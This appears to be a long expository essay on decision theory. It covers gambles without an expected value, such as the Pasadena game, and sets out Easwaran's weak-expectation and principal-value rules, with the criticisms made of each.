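# Easwaran's principal-value rule for gambles without an expected value

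## The Pasadena game and the case for weak expectations

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. Its standard rule is to prefer the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of the gamble's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Payoffs are measured in units of utility, which represent how good an outcome is for the agent. A fair coin toss that pays 2 units or nothing has an expected value of 1, so the rule treats it as equal to getting 1 unit for certain.

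Some gambles have no expected value because the sum of their probability-weighted payoffs depends on the order of the terms. The best known is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in *Vexing Expectations* (2004). In *Strong and Weak Expectations* (2008), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing such gambles by their "weak expectation", roughly the figure that average winnings approach over many plays. He proposed a broader rule in 2014.

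### When the order of adding matters

The order in which a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, are added can matter only when there are infinitely many of them. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) sets out a simple test, which is to add the positive products and the negative products separately. If both totals are finite, every order gives the same sum. For example, if the positive products are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, totalling 4/3, and the negative ones are −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on, totalling −2/3, every order gives 2/3. If just one total is infinite, the gamble has an infinite expected value of that sign, again in every order. If both are infinite, there is no total that all orders share, so the gamble has no expected value.

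A series is conditionally convergent if it has a finite sum in one order and different sums in other orders. The Riemann rearrangement theorem, which Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) apply to gambles without an expected value in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, shows that the terms of such a series can be reordered to give any sum. To get 100, for example, one can add positive terms until the running total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below, and so on. Neither kind of term runs out, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too.

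### Three games

In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2^*n*/*n* units when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even. The table lists the game's first few payoffs alongside those of two related games.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Pasadena payoff × probability | Altadena payoff | St. Petersburg payoff |
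|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 | 16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 37/5 | 32 |

The Pasadena products form the alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to ln 2 (about 0.69) when the terms are added in the order of the tosses. But the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the series converges only conditionally.

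Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, which sums to 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. If *S* is the sum in the order of the tosses, then *S*/2 is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …. When we add the two series, matching equal denominators, the 1/2 cancels the −1/2, the two −1/4 terms combine into −1/2, the 1/6 cancels the −1/6, and the two −1/8 terms combine into −1/4. This leaves 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which has exactly the terms of the original series in the new order and sums to 1.5*S*.

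The two calculations use the same coin, payoffs and probabilities, and differ only in the order of the rows in the payoff table. As Nover and Hájek put the problem, one can apparently make the game look as attractive or unattractive as one likes by rewriting the table. They considered and rejected three solutions: a privileged order of adding, a restriction to finitely many states, and a ceiling on utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, grants that some axiom systems force utility to be bounded, which keeps the game from arising, but repeats Nover and Hájek's complaint that the theory offers no reason for putting the bound at any particular value. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, disagreed with Nover and Hájek about ordering, arguing that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order and that the real trouble with Pasadena is that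 the theory delivers several conflicting verdicts.

The older St. Petersburg game has a determinate expected value, though an infinite one. It pays 2^*n* units when the first heads comes on toss *n*, so each payoff multiplied by its probability is exactly 1, and the sum of these products is infinite. Many people find that absurd as a guide to what they should pay to play, but the order of adding makes no difference because the game has no losses.

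The Altadena game pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state, which is a very clear reason to prefer it. Yet Altadena's gains and losses also both add up to infinity, so it has no expected value either. Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that standard theory permits the agent to choose either game, since neither has the higher expected value.

The axioms behind the standard rule don't exclude perverse valuations. In a 2008 paper, Terrence Fine showed that one can give the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games any finite values and remain consistent with all preferences among gambles of finite expected value. The axioms connect gambles through mixtures. A lottery that gives the agent either gamble A or gamble B must be worth the weighted average of the two. But a lottery with any chance of Pasadena in it also has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses,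 so the theory hasn't already fixed its value either. Mixtures therefore can't fix Pasadena's value at ln 2 rather than at 1,000 or −5. An agent can satisfy the axioms while valuing Pasadena at 10 and Altadena at 3, and so prefer Pasadena even though it pays less in every state.

In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover took Fine's result as a reductio of the standard theory and called for new axioms. Even if we keep the standard theory, consistency with its axioms cannot settle what the Pasadena game is worth, so we need a further principle. Easwaran looked for one in the long-run behavior of repeated plays.

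### Strong and weak expectation

The laws of large numbers connect a gamble's expected value with its average payoff over many independent plays. If the expected value is finite, the running average converges to it with probability 1 under the strong law, so the average eventually stays within any given margin of the expected value. Under the weak law, the probability that the average after *n* plays is within any given margin of the expected value approaches 1 as *n* grows.

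The strong law concerns a whole endless run of plays, while the weak law concerns one date at a time. An average can be very likely to be close to a value on any given date far in the future and still stray from it infinitely often. Similarly, if a lift breaks down on day *n* with probability 1/*n*, independently of other days, a breakdown on any given day far in the future is very unlikely. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the lift breaks down infinitely many times with probability 1.

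Easwaran turned each law into a definition. A gamble's strong expectation is the number to which its running average converges with probability 1, if there is one. Its weak expectation is the number *v* such that, for any fixed margin, the average after *n* plays lies within that margin of *v* with a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

Vallentyne and Lauwers report, citing a probability textbook by Richard Durrett, that a gamble has a finite strong expectation exactly when it has a finite expected value, and that the two are equal. Finite strong expectations therefore add nothing to the standard rule. Every gamble with a finite expected value also has a weak expectation equal to it, so valuing these gambles by weak expectation agrees with the standard rule. Some gambles with no expected value also have a weak expectation.

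### The thin-tails test

A criterion due to William Feller picks out which gambles these are. A gamble has the finite weak expectation *v* exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It has thin tails: *x* times the probability of a payoff larger than *x* in size goes to zero as *x* grows.
2. Its truncated expectations converge to *v*. To truncate at *n*, replace every payoff larger than *n* in size with zero and take the expected value of what is left, which always exists because the remaining payoffs are bounded.

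Suppose an agent plays *N* times. The chance that at least one payoff is larger than *N* in size is at most *N* times the chance of such a payoff on a single play, and thin tails make that product approach zero as *N* grows. So for large *N*, the agent's payoffs are very probably the same as they would be in the game truncated at *N*. The truncated game has an ordinary expected value, and thin tails also guarantee that the average of *N* plays clusters around it more tightly as *N* grows. If the truncated expectations approach *v*, so does the average, in probability.

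The Pasadena game meets both conditions. For the first, let *x* = 2^*n*/*n*, the size of the payoff when heads first comes on toss *n*. From *n* = 2 onwards, a larger payoff requires the first *n* tosses all to land tails, which has probability 1/2^*n*. Multiplying *x* by this probability gives 1/*n*, which goes to zero. The product rises as *x* increases towards the next payoff size, but it stays below 2/(*n* + 1), which also goes to zero. For the second condition, truncating at 2^*n*/*n* keeps only the outcomes in which heads comes within the first *n* tosses, so the truncated expectation is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … up to the term in 1/*n*. This sum is about 0.646 after ten terms and about 0.688 after a hundred, and it converges to ln 2.

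The St. Petersburg game fails both conditions. The chance of a payoff above 2^*n* is 1/2^*n*, so the product of 2^*n* and that chance is always 1 and does not approach 0. The expectation truncated at 2^*n* is *n*, which grows without limit.

As Vallentyne and Lauwers point out, the criterion adds products in order of the absolute size of the payoff. In Pasadena this matches the order of the tosses, because a later first heads never brings a payoff of smaller absolute size. The calculation may therefore look like it uses the privileged ordering that Nover and Hájek refused to grant. But the order of addition follows from the definition of weak expectation, which depends only on the average of repeated plays, and rearranging the rows of a payoff table doesn't change what those plays pay. I think the best thing about the proposal is that it derives the value from the game's behaviour in this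 way.

Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena on every play, which raises every average by 1, so its weak expectation is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Sprenger and Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, describe simulations in which the two games' averages typically end up near ln 2 and 1 + ln 2. An agent who values the games by their weak expectations prefers Altadena by one unit, as the state-by-state comparison suggests, and loses the freedom that Fine's result left open.

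### The argument from repeated play

Easwaran argued for treating a gamble's weak expectation, the number its average payoff approaches over many plays, as its price. The weak expectation of the Pasadena game is ln 2, or about 0.693. If an agent pays 0.80 for each play, the probability that the average payoff is below 0.75 approaches 1 as the number of plays grows, so the agent almost certainly loses more than 0.05 units per play in the long run. At 0.60 a play, the agent is almost certain to be ahead after enough plays. The same reasoning works for any price above or below ln 2, however small the gap, so ln 2 is the only price that separates near-certain loss from near-certain gain.

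The argument concerns what happens in the limit, and the Pasadena game approaches its limit so slowly that "enough" plays can be a very large number. In a million plays, there is still about a 6% chance that some single payoff exceeds a million units in size, which would shift the average by more than one unit. Reducing the chance of a single payoff shifting the average that much to 1% takes roughly 10^28 plays.

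Easwaran tentatively proposed that the long-run payout of repeated plays constrains the value of a single play. The plays are independent and indistinguishable, so if paying 0.80 for each is almost sure to leave the agent with a net loss, it is natural to conclude that 0.80 is too much for any one of them. Vallentyne and Lauwers find the resulting rule compelling, though critics doubt the step from many plays to one.

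The weak law does not imply that Pasadena's running average ever settles. Sprenger and Heesen report Easwaran's proof that, with probability 1, the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. A payoff larger than 100*k* in size on play *k* shifts the average by about 100 or more. The chance of such a payoff on any particular late play is tiny, but these chances add up to infinity over the whole run because the sizes of Pasadena's payoffs have an infinite expected value. Such payoffs therefore keep arriving, both as gains and as losses, at longer and longer intervals.

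The repeated-play argument therefore depends on fixing the number of plays in advance. If an ordinary gamble is priced above its expected value, the strong law guarantees that an agent who keeps playing eventually falls behind for good. But an agent who pays 100 units for every play of the Pasadena game, with unlimited time and credit, will with probability 1 be ahead at some point and can stop there.

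## The principal-value rule and the games it can value

Some games have neither an expected value nor a weak expectation, as Easwaran acknowledged when he proposed weak expectations. In 2014 the journal *Mind* published two papers back to back with rules that cover more games. Jeremy Gwiazda, in *Orderly Expectations*, proposed adding the weighted payoffs in a fixed order. Easwaran, in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations*, instead used a growing cut-off.

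### Adding from the smallest payoff outwards

Gwiazda argued that, contrary to widespread belief, adding a game's products of payoff and probability in the order set by its mechanism does not lead to the correct value. For the Pasadena game, the obvious order is that of the tosses. But imagine a machine that offers the same payoffs with the same probabilities and settles the outcomes in a different sequence. It first determines whether the player gets 2, then whether the player gets 8/3, then whether the player gets −2, and so on, with two gains for each loss. Added in this order, the products come to 1.5 ln 2. Yet an agent who plays the machine many times has exactly the same prospects as one who tosses the coin, and the average winnings approach ln 2 either way.

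Gwiazda instead proposed adding the products in increasing order of the payoffs' absolute size. This order depends only on the payoffs and their probabilities, so the coin and the machine both get the value ln 2. Gwiazda in effect kept the order built into Feller's criterion for weak expectations and dropped the requirement of thin tails.

The rule needs repair, however, because some gambles have no smallest payoff. Consider a game that pays 1 + 1/*k* with probability 1/2^*k*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The payoffs are 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, ..., falling towards 1 without reaching it. The game has an expected value of 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, but an agent can't add the products of payoff and probability from the smallest payoff upwards, because there is no smallest payoff to start from.

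Gwiazda offered the rule for conditionally convergent games, and this isn't one, so one might use the expected value here. But the problem returns if a fair coin decides whether the agent plays this game or Pasadena, because the combined gamble has no expected value and still has no smallest payoff.

The rule also leaves open which term comes first when a gain and a loss have the same absolute size, and if the products of payoff and probability are large enough, the running total never converges. A gamble that can pay any number on a continuous scale has no list of terms to put in order.

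### Replacing the order with a cut-off

Easwaran's repair is to stop adding payoffs one at a time and work with truncated expectations instead. The principal value is their limit as the cut-off *n* grows:

PV(*X*) = lim E(*X*ₙ) as *n* → ∞, where *X*ₙ equals *X* if |*X*| ≤ *n* and 0 otherwise.

The name comes from calculus, where the Cauchy principal value of an integral is the limit obtained by extending both ends of the range at the same rate.

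As the cut-off rises, the Pasadena game's payoffs enter the truncated expectation one or two at a time. With a cut-off of 2.5, as in an illustration by Meacham, only the payoffs 2 and −2 count. Multiplied by their probabilities, they contribute 1 and −1/2, so the truncated expectation is 0.5. Once the cut-off passes 2.67, the payoff 8/3 raises it to 0.83. The loss of 4 then lowers it to 0.58, the gain of 6.4 raises it to 0.78, and it converges to ln 2 as the cut-off keeps rising.

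For the game that pays 1 + 1/*k*, any cut-off of 2 or more includes every payoff, so the principal value is 1 + ln 2, the same as the expected value. The principal value equals the expected value for every gamble whose expected value is finite. The coin toss between that game and Pasadena has a principal value of about 1.19, the average of 1 + ln 2 and ln 2, because its truncated expectation at each cut-off is the average of the two games' truncated expectations.

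An agent can also compare a game that has a principal value with a sure thing. The Pasadena game's principal value is positive, so Easwaran's rule implies, as Meacham notes, that playing it is better than doing nothing.

### Why the value must be stable

A cut-off at *n* and −*n* is centred on zero, which is awkward because the zero of a utility scale is conventional, like the zero of the Celsius scale. Changing the unit is harmless, since doubling every payoff doubles the principal value, but moving the zero can cause problems.

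For example, the symmetric St. Petersburg game pays 2^*k* with probability 1/2^*k* and −2^*k* with the same probability, for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each gain and its matching loss enter at the same cut-off and cancel. Every truncated expectation is therefore 0, and so is the principal value.

Now add one unit to every payoff. The gains become 5, 9, 17 and so on, and the losses become 3, 7, 15 and so on. Each loss now enters slightly before its partner:

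| Cut-off | Payoff that has just entered | Truncated expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −7 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −15 | −0.19 |
| 17 | 17 | 0.88 |

At larger cut-offs, the truncated expectation keeps alternating between about 0 and about 1, so the raised game has no principal value. The swing is still about 1 when the raise is smaller. If every payoff goes up by 0.001, the truncated expectation eventually alternates between about 0.001 and about −0.999, because the products on either side of the cut-off are still close to 1 in size.

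An agent who used the value 0 anyway would prefer the original game to a certain loss of 0.1. If one unit is added to both options, the choice is between the raised game and a certain gain of 0.9, and the rule no longer ranks them. In the 2022 working paper *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson finds this implausible because adding the same amount to both options shouldn't change their ranking. Wilkinson gives a moral example in which some additional happy lives were lived in ancient Egypt. Those lives would add the same value to every outcome available today, and it would be absurd if the right choice now depended on them.

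The remedy is to use a principal value only when it is stable, meaning that raising every payoff by *c* raises the principal value by exactly *c*. Easwaran found a condition on the tails that secures this. As Meacham states it, a gamble *X* has stable tails if there is some positive number ε for which

(*n* − ε) · P(|*X*| > *n* − ε) − (*n* + ε) · P(|*X*| > *n* + ε) → 0 as *n* → ∞.

Both terms have the form *x* · P(|*X*| > *x*), the same quantity that must go to zero for the tails to be thin. Here it may converge to another number, or even grow without limit, as long as it hardly changes from one side of *n* to the other. After rearranging, the condition is simply that *n* times the probability of a payoff within ε of *n* in size must go to zero.

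Stable tails ensure that adding a constant *c* to every payoff raises the gamble's value by *c*. The addition moves gains between *n* − *c* and *n* above the upper cut-off, and losses between −*n* − *c* and −*n* inside the lower one. Both changes reduce the truncated expectation, by roughly *n* times the probability of the payoffs that cross. Stability makes this reduction approach zero as *n* grows, even when *c* is larger than ε, because a wider band can be divided into several narrow ones. The payoffs that stay inside the cut-offs each rise by *c*, and their total probability approaches 1, so the limit rises by *c*.

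In the symmetric St. Petersburg game, payoffs of size 2^*k* have a combined probability of 2/2^*k*. Multiplying this probability by 2^*k* gives 2 for every *k*, so the tails are unstable.

If a game and its raised version both have finite principal values, those values differ by exactly *c*. Any other difference would require the payoffs near *n* to have probabilities that shrink only like 1/*n*, and over successive bands these would add up to more than 1. So when an unstable game is raised, either its value shifts by the correct amount or the raised version has no principal value.

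Stability can also be described by keeping the payoffs fixed and moving the window. Raising every payoff by *c* has the same effect on which payoffs count as lowering both cut-offs by *c*, so a principal value is stable when windows with different centres give the same value. This resembles Lauwers and Vallentyne's earlier proposal to value gambles by agreement among a family of admissible ways of covering their payoffs and probabilities.

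### Games beyond the reach of weak expectation

When a gamble has thin tails, both terms in Easwaran's stability condition go to zero, so the condition is met. The principal value also uses the same truncated expectations as Feller's criterion. Every gamble with a finite weak expectation therefore has a stable principal value equal to it, and the 2014 rule keeps all the verdicts of the 2008 rule.

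The principal-value rule also values some games that Easwaran's earlier rule, weak expectation, does not. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proved that some gambles like the Pasadena game have no weak expectation. Meacham cites one of Bartha's cases, the Arroyo game, as one that the principal-value rule can value.

A simple game, called the alternating game here, illustrates the difference between the two rules. Its outcomes are numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome *n* has probability 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The player gains *n* + 1 when *n* is odd and loses *n* + 1 when *n* is even. The payoffs are therefore 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same products as in the Pasadena game.

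This game's extreme payoffs are much more likely than those of the Pasadena game. The probability of a payoff larger than *N* in size is 1/*N* for every whole number *N*, so *N* times that probability is always 1 and the tails are not thin. In a long run of *N* plays, the chance of at least one payoff larger than *N* in size is about 63%, however large *N* becomes. Any such payoff moves the average by more than one unit. In the Pasadena game, the chance of such a payoff in *N* plays falls towards zero as *N* grows.

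The alternating game therefore has no weak expectation. But its truncated expectations are 1, 1 − 1/2, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which converge to ln 2. The tails are stable because the probability of a payoff of size *n* is roughly 1/*n*², and *n* times that probability goes to zero. So the game has a stable principal value of ln 2, and adding one unit to every payoff raises that value to 1 + ln 2.

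The Cauchy distribution is the standard continuous case. J. McKenzie Alexander brought it into decision theory in *Decision Theory Meets the Witch of Agnesi* (2012), which Easwaran's paper cites. A Cauchy game can pay any real number *x*, with probability density 1/(π(1 + *x*²)), a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with slowly falling tails. The gains and losses, weighted by probability, each have an infinite total, so the game has no expected value despite its symmetry.

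The average payoff doesn't converge when a Cauchy game is played repeatedly. Lecture notes from Purdue University's *Laws of large numbers* course show that the average of any number of independent Cauchy payoffs has the same Cauchy distribution as one payoff. After a million plays, the average still has a 50% chance of having an absolute value greater than 1, the same chance as the payoff from a single play.

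With a symmetric cut-off, though, the gains and losses cancel at every *n*, which gives a principal value of 0. This value is stable because the density near *n* is about 1/(π*n*²). The cut-off has to be symmetric, because limits of −*n* and 2*n* would give (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22. As *The truncated Cauchy paradox* points out, a suitable choice of limits can produce any value.

The principal value can be stable even with heavier tails. In the published version of *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson describes the Aquila game, a simplified model of the total moral value of the far future. Its density is symmetric about zero and shrinks roughly like 1/|*x*|^1.5. Among *N* plays, the largest payoff is typically on the order of *N*² in size and moves the average by on the order of *N*, so the average becomes more erratic with repeated play. Yet *n* times the density at *n* still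 goes to zero, and the principal value is again 0 and stable.

These results depend on a close balance between the tails. For example, a Cauchy game with a value of 0 no longer has a finite value if the total probability of gains is raised to 50.5% and that of losses is lowered to 49.5%, with the shape of each half unchanged. The truncated expectation is then only about 0.09 at a cut-off of one million, but it keeps rising with the logarithm of the cut-off and has no finite limit.

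### What the rule covers

Meacham extends the rule to allow infinite values, and doesn't require stable tails for them. This exemption lets the rule apply to the St. Petersburg game, which plausibly has infinite value but has unstable tails.

The extension also covers some games whose expected value is undefined. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe one with Pasadena's losses but much larger gains, of 4, 64, 1,024 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. Its expected value is undefined because the probability-weighted gains and losses both have infinite totals. But the gains grow so much faster than the losses that the truncated expectations go to plus infinity.

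Other games have stable tails, but their truncated expectations have no limit. Meacham's Varying Pasadena game has payoffs of the same sizes and probabilities as the Pasadena game, but with the signs arranged differently. The payoffs are positive until the next gain would take the truncated expectation above 2, then negative until the next loss would take it below 1, and so on for ever. The first three payoffs are gains and the next four are losses. From the first payoff onwards, the truncated expectations stay between 1 and 2 but never converge, so neither of Easwaran's rules assigns the game a value.

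The table compares the three rules, with only finite values counted for weak expectations and stable principal values.

| Game | Expected value | Weak expectation | Stable principal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1/*k* with probability 1/2^*k* | 1 + ln 2 | 1 + ln 2 | 1 + ln 2 |
| Pasadena | none | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Altadena | none | 1 + ln 2 | 1 + ln 2 |
| Alternating game | none | none | ln 2 |
| Cauchy | none | none | 0 |
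| Aquila | none | none | 0 |
| Symmetric St. Petersburg | none | none | none (principal value 0, but unstable) |
| Varying Pasadena | none | none | none (no limit) |
| St. Petersburg | infinite | none | none (truncated expectations go to infinity) |

### Easwaran's agnosticism

Meacham reports that Easwaran said he was agnostic about whether rational agents must value gambles this way, because he lacked a principled argument for the move to principal values. According to Wilkinson, Easwaran's paper raises the objection that its way of taking the limit is arbitrary.

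The argument from repeated play, which supported weak expectations, does not extend to the games that the newer rule adds. If an agent pays 0.1 for each play of the Cauchy game, slightly more than its principal value of 0, the chance of being behind is about 53% after one play and still about 53% after a million. If the agent instead paid slightly more than the weak expectation for each play of the Pasadena game, the chance of being behind would approach 100% as the number of plays grew.

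Meacham finds principal values plausible even without such an argument and includes them in his own theory, but he also offers a version without them for readers who disagree.

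## Does a limit say what one play is worth?

Easwaran argued in 2008 that ln 2 is the right price for a single Pasadena game because it is the break-even price in a long series of them. Most of the published criticism is about this step from many plays to one, and it predates the 2014 principal-value rule. Some of it also applies to that rule, which values a single play by a limit too but can't always be justified by repeated play.

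### From many plays to one

In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Alexander concluded that agents shouldn't price a single play by its weak expectation without also considering further information.

One such game is Pasadena with a single payoff changed. In Pasadena, the player loses about 36 million units if heads first comes on toss 30. The altered game adds 2^30 units (about 1.07 billion) to that payoff and leaves the rest alone. The payoff has probability 1/2^30, so the weak expectation rises by exactly 1, to 1 + ln 2, which is also Altadena's. But Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena on every play, while the altered game differs from Pasadena about once in a billion plays. Over a million plays on the same coin, there is a 99.9% chance that the altered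 game and Pasadena pay exactly the same amounts.

The obvious reply is that the standard expected-value rule has this feature too. Under that rule, a ticket with a 1/2^30 chance of 2^30 units is worth 1 unit, although a single ticket will almost certainly pay nothing. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore accepts that the value of one play can depend on outcomes it almost certainly won't produce.

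The reply has some force, but the two cases differ in what else supports the price. The axioms of utility theory tie the ticket's value to the agent's other preferences, whether or not anyone ever plays twice. Fine's result means that they don't do this for the Pasadena game, so the long run is the only support for its price. Hájek and Nover discussed Easwaran's proposal in the same 2008 paper in which they asked for new axioms. An axiom that equated the value of one play with its weak expectation would provide the missing support, but a critic who doubts the step from many plays to one would have the same reason to doubt the axiom. According to Sprenger and Heesen, neither Easwaran nor Hájek and Nover gave a final verdict.

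Two of the rule's defenders, Vallentyne and Lauwers, disagree about its scope. According to a note in their paper, Vallentyne finds the 2008 rule compelling without restriction, but Lauwers accepts it only for one-stage lotteries, not for compound ones, in which the prize may be another gamble.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

After any fixed number of plays, there is still some chance that the Pasadena game's average payoff is far from ln 2. Sprenger and Heesen argue that an agent who treats ln 2 as the right price must be ignoring that chance, much as people ignore the risk of dying when they cross a street. They ask why the agent should ignore both unlikely gains and unlikely losses.

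A single Pasadena game shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent ignores every loss from toss 12 onwards. These losses have a combined probability of only 1 in 3,072, but ignoring them leaves a finite expected loss and an infinite expected gain, so the game is worth more than any finite sum. If the agent instead ignores every gain from toss 11 onwards, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,536, the game becomes infinitely bad. Sprenger and Heesen apply the argument to the average of many plays. It works equally well there because the average also has infinite expected gains and losses.

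A defender of weak expectations might insist on discounting both ends evenly. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this begs the question because it assumes a privileged way of neglecting outcomes. Nover and Hájek had already denied that there is a privileged order of adding outcomes.

A better answer is that the agent who drops only the losses gets an infinite value entirely from very unlikely gains. Whatever probability the agent regards as negligible, the value is infinite only because of gains whose total probability is smaller than that. Someone who really ignored such probabilities would ignore these gains too. The weak expectation doesn't depend on which unlikely outcomes the agent drops. After removing any set of outcomes with very low total probability, the average payoff over a long series of plays is still almost certain to be close to ln 2.

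This answer shows that the average will almost certainly be close to ln 2 after many plays, but it doesn't show that the exceptions are unimportant. If a gamble has a finite expected value, the expected distance between the average and that value shrinks to zero as the number of plays grows. For the Pasadena game, the expected distance from ln 2 is infinite after any number of plays. An agent who pays more than ln 2 per play will almost certainly lose money over many plays. Whether ln 2 is the right price depends on whether that near-certainty is enough reason to reject a higher price, despite the exceptions.

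In 2011 Sprenger and Heesen objected that the 2008 rule begs the question, but their objection applies better to the 2014 rule, because the principal value is defined using a cut-off and a weak expectation is not. When a game has no weak expectation, the agent needs some other reason to cut off gains and losses at the same size.

*Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Smith 2014), published in the same issue of *Mind* as the principal-value rule, offers a rival theory. Smith holds that rationality doesn't require agents to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability, so they may ignore such outcomes when valuing a gamble. In a simple version, an agent who ignores any Pasadena outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000 keeps the first nine tosses and values the game at about 0.75. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the agent keeps nineteen tosses and values it at about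 0.72. The method needs no limit or repeated play, but the value it gives depends on the threshold.

Smith accepts a limited violation of "evaluative compositionality", the principle that the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes determine its value. Hájek's reply in the same issue includes a case in which Smith must treat gambles with identical probabilities and payoffs differently.

Two lottery wheels show how a threshold can have this effect. The first has 100 equal slots and pays 500 units on one of them. The second has 10,000 equal slots and pays 500 units on 100 of them. Both give a 1% chance of 500 units. But if the agent considers each slot separately and ignores any slot with a probability below 1 in 1,000, the first wheel is worth 5 units and the second is worth nothing. Treating all the winning slots as one outcome solves this case, but the theory then needs a rule for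 grouping outcomes.

Meacham counts Smith among the philosophers who reject Stochastic Equivalence, the principle that two acts with the same probabilities of the same utilities are either both permissible or both impermissible. Meacham considers the principle about as secure as any in decision theory. Both of Easwaran's rules satisfy it, because they depend only on a gamble's payoffs and their probabilities.

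### Agreement under bounded utility

Sprenger and Heesen don't dismiss weak expectations altogether, but they treat the payoffs as money and assume that each agent's utility for money is bounded above and below. They argue that if utility had no bound, an agent would trade a long and happy life for a tiny chance of something even better. With these bounds, every game has an expected utility, and the Pasadena game has a definite price for each agent.

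Two agents can put very different prices on a single play. Suppose one agent's utility for *x* dollars is *x*/(100 + |*x*|), which levels off at 1 for gains and −1 for losses. This agent would pay about 68 cents for one Pasadena game. A second agent, whose utility is *x*/(1 + *x*) for gains and 100*x*/(100 + |*x*|) for losses, levelling off at 1 and −100, would play only if paid about 59 cents. Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in such disagreement, since it comes from different attitudes to very large gains and losses.

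But suppose each agent will receive the average payoff of *n* plays. Sprenger and Heesen prove that every agent's price for this averaged game approaches the weak expectation as *n* grows, so both agents end up near 69 cents. For large *n*, the average has a probability of at least 1 − ε of falling within a narrow margin of ln 2, where its utility is close to that of ln 2. The proof also requires a bound *C* on the size of utilities, so that the remaining outcomes can shift the expected utility by at most 2*C*ε, which becomes negligible as ε shrinks.

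The theorem explains why ln 2 seems right, but it doesn't make ln 2 the price of one play. Sprenger and Heesen note that it doesn't fix the price of the total from *n* plays either, because bounded utility isn't proportional to money. Treating the payoffs as money also changes the original puzzle, in which they were units of utility. Sprenger and Heesen accept this change because they doubt that a consistent theory of rational choice exists for such games when utility is unbounded.

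The theorem also requires a weak expectation, so it doesn't support the values that only the 2014 rule assigns. In the Cauchy game, the average of a million plays has the same distribution as one play, so each agent sets the same price for the average as for a single play. The first agent's price is $0 and the second's is about −$1.24, and averaging more plays doesn't bring the two prices closer.

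### When the average never settles

The average of *N* independent Cauchy payoffs has the same distribution as one payoff because the spread of the sum grows as fast as *N*. One can check this with characteristic functions, which determine a distribution and multiply when one adds independent payoffs. A Cauchy payoff has the characteristic function e^(−|*t*|). Dividing the payoff by *N* gives e^(−|*t*|/*N*), and multiplying *N* of these gives e^(−|*t*|) again.

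At a price of *p* a play, the chance of being behind is therefore 1/2 + arctan(*p*)/π, however many plays there are. Because more plays don't change this chance, the argument for ln 2 in the Pasadena game doesn't work for 0 here. The Aquila game has heavier tails, and the spread of its average eventually becomes much larger than any fixed price. Even if an agent paid 1,000 units a play, the chance of being behind would fall towards 50% as the number of plays grew.

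Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively conclude that judgments of value must rest on how long-run averages behave, so there is no basis for a judgment in cases where the averages don't support one. On this view, the 2014 rule is wrong in exactly the cases where it goes beyond the 2008 rule. They call the restriction controversial and don't try to defend it in the paper.

Repeated play does offer a weaker argument for principal values. At a price of 0, a Cauchy player is as likely to be ahead as behind after any number of plays, and no other price has this property. In the alternating game, the distribution of the average approaches a Cauchy curve centred on ln 2 and wider by a factor of π/2, so at a price of ln 2 the chance of being ahead approaches 50%. But even odds are a poor test of a price in general, because a bet that wins 1 unit on heads and loses 100 on tails also has even odds.

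### Unequal cut-offs

The principal-value rule moves both cut-offs outwards at the same rate. Wilkinson traces the complaint that this is arbitrary to Alexander's *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (2012) and Easwaran's own 2014 paper. One can test how much the choice matters by cutting off losses at −*n* and gains at 2*n* instead.

For the Cauchy game, the truncated expectation is then the integral of *x*/(π(1 + *x*²)) from −*n* to 2*n*:

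(1/2π) · [ln(1 + 4*n*²) − ln(1 + *n*²)] → (ln 4)/(2π) = (ln 2)/π ≈ 0.22.

If we cut off losses at *n* and gains at *kn*, the limit as *n* grows is (ln *k*)/π. The game is then worth 1 when the cut-off for gains is about 23 times the cut-off for losses.

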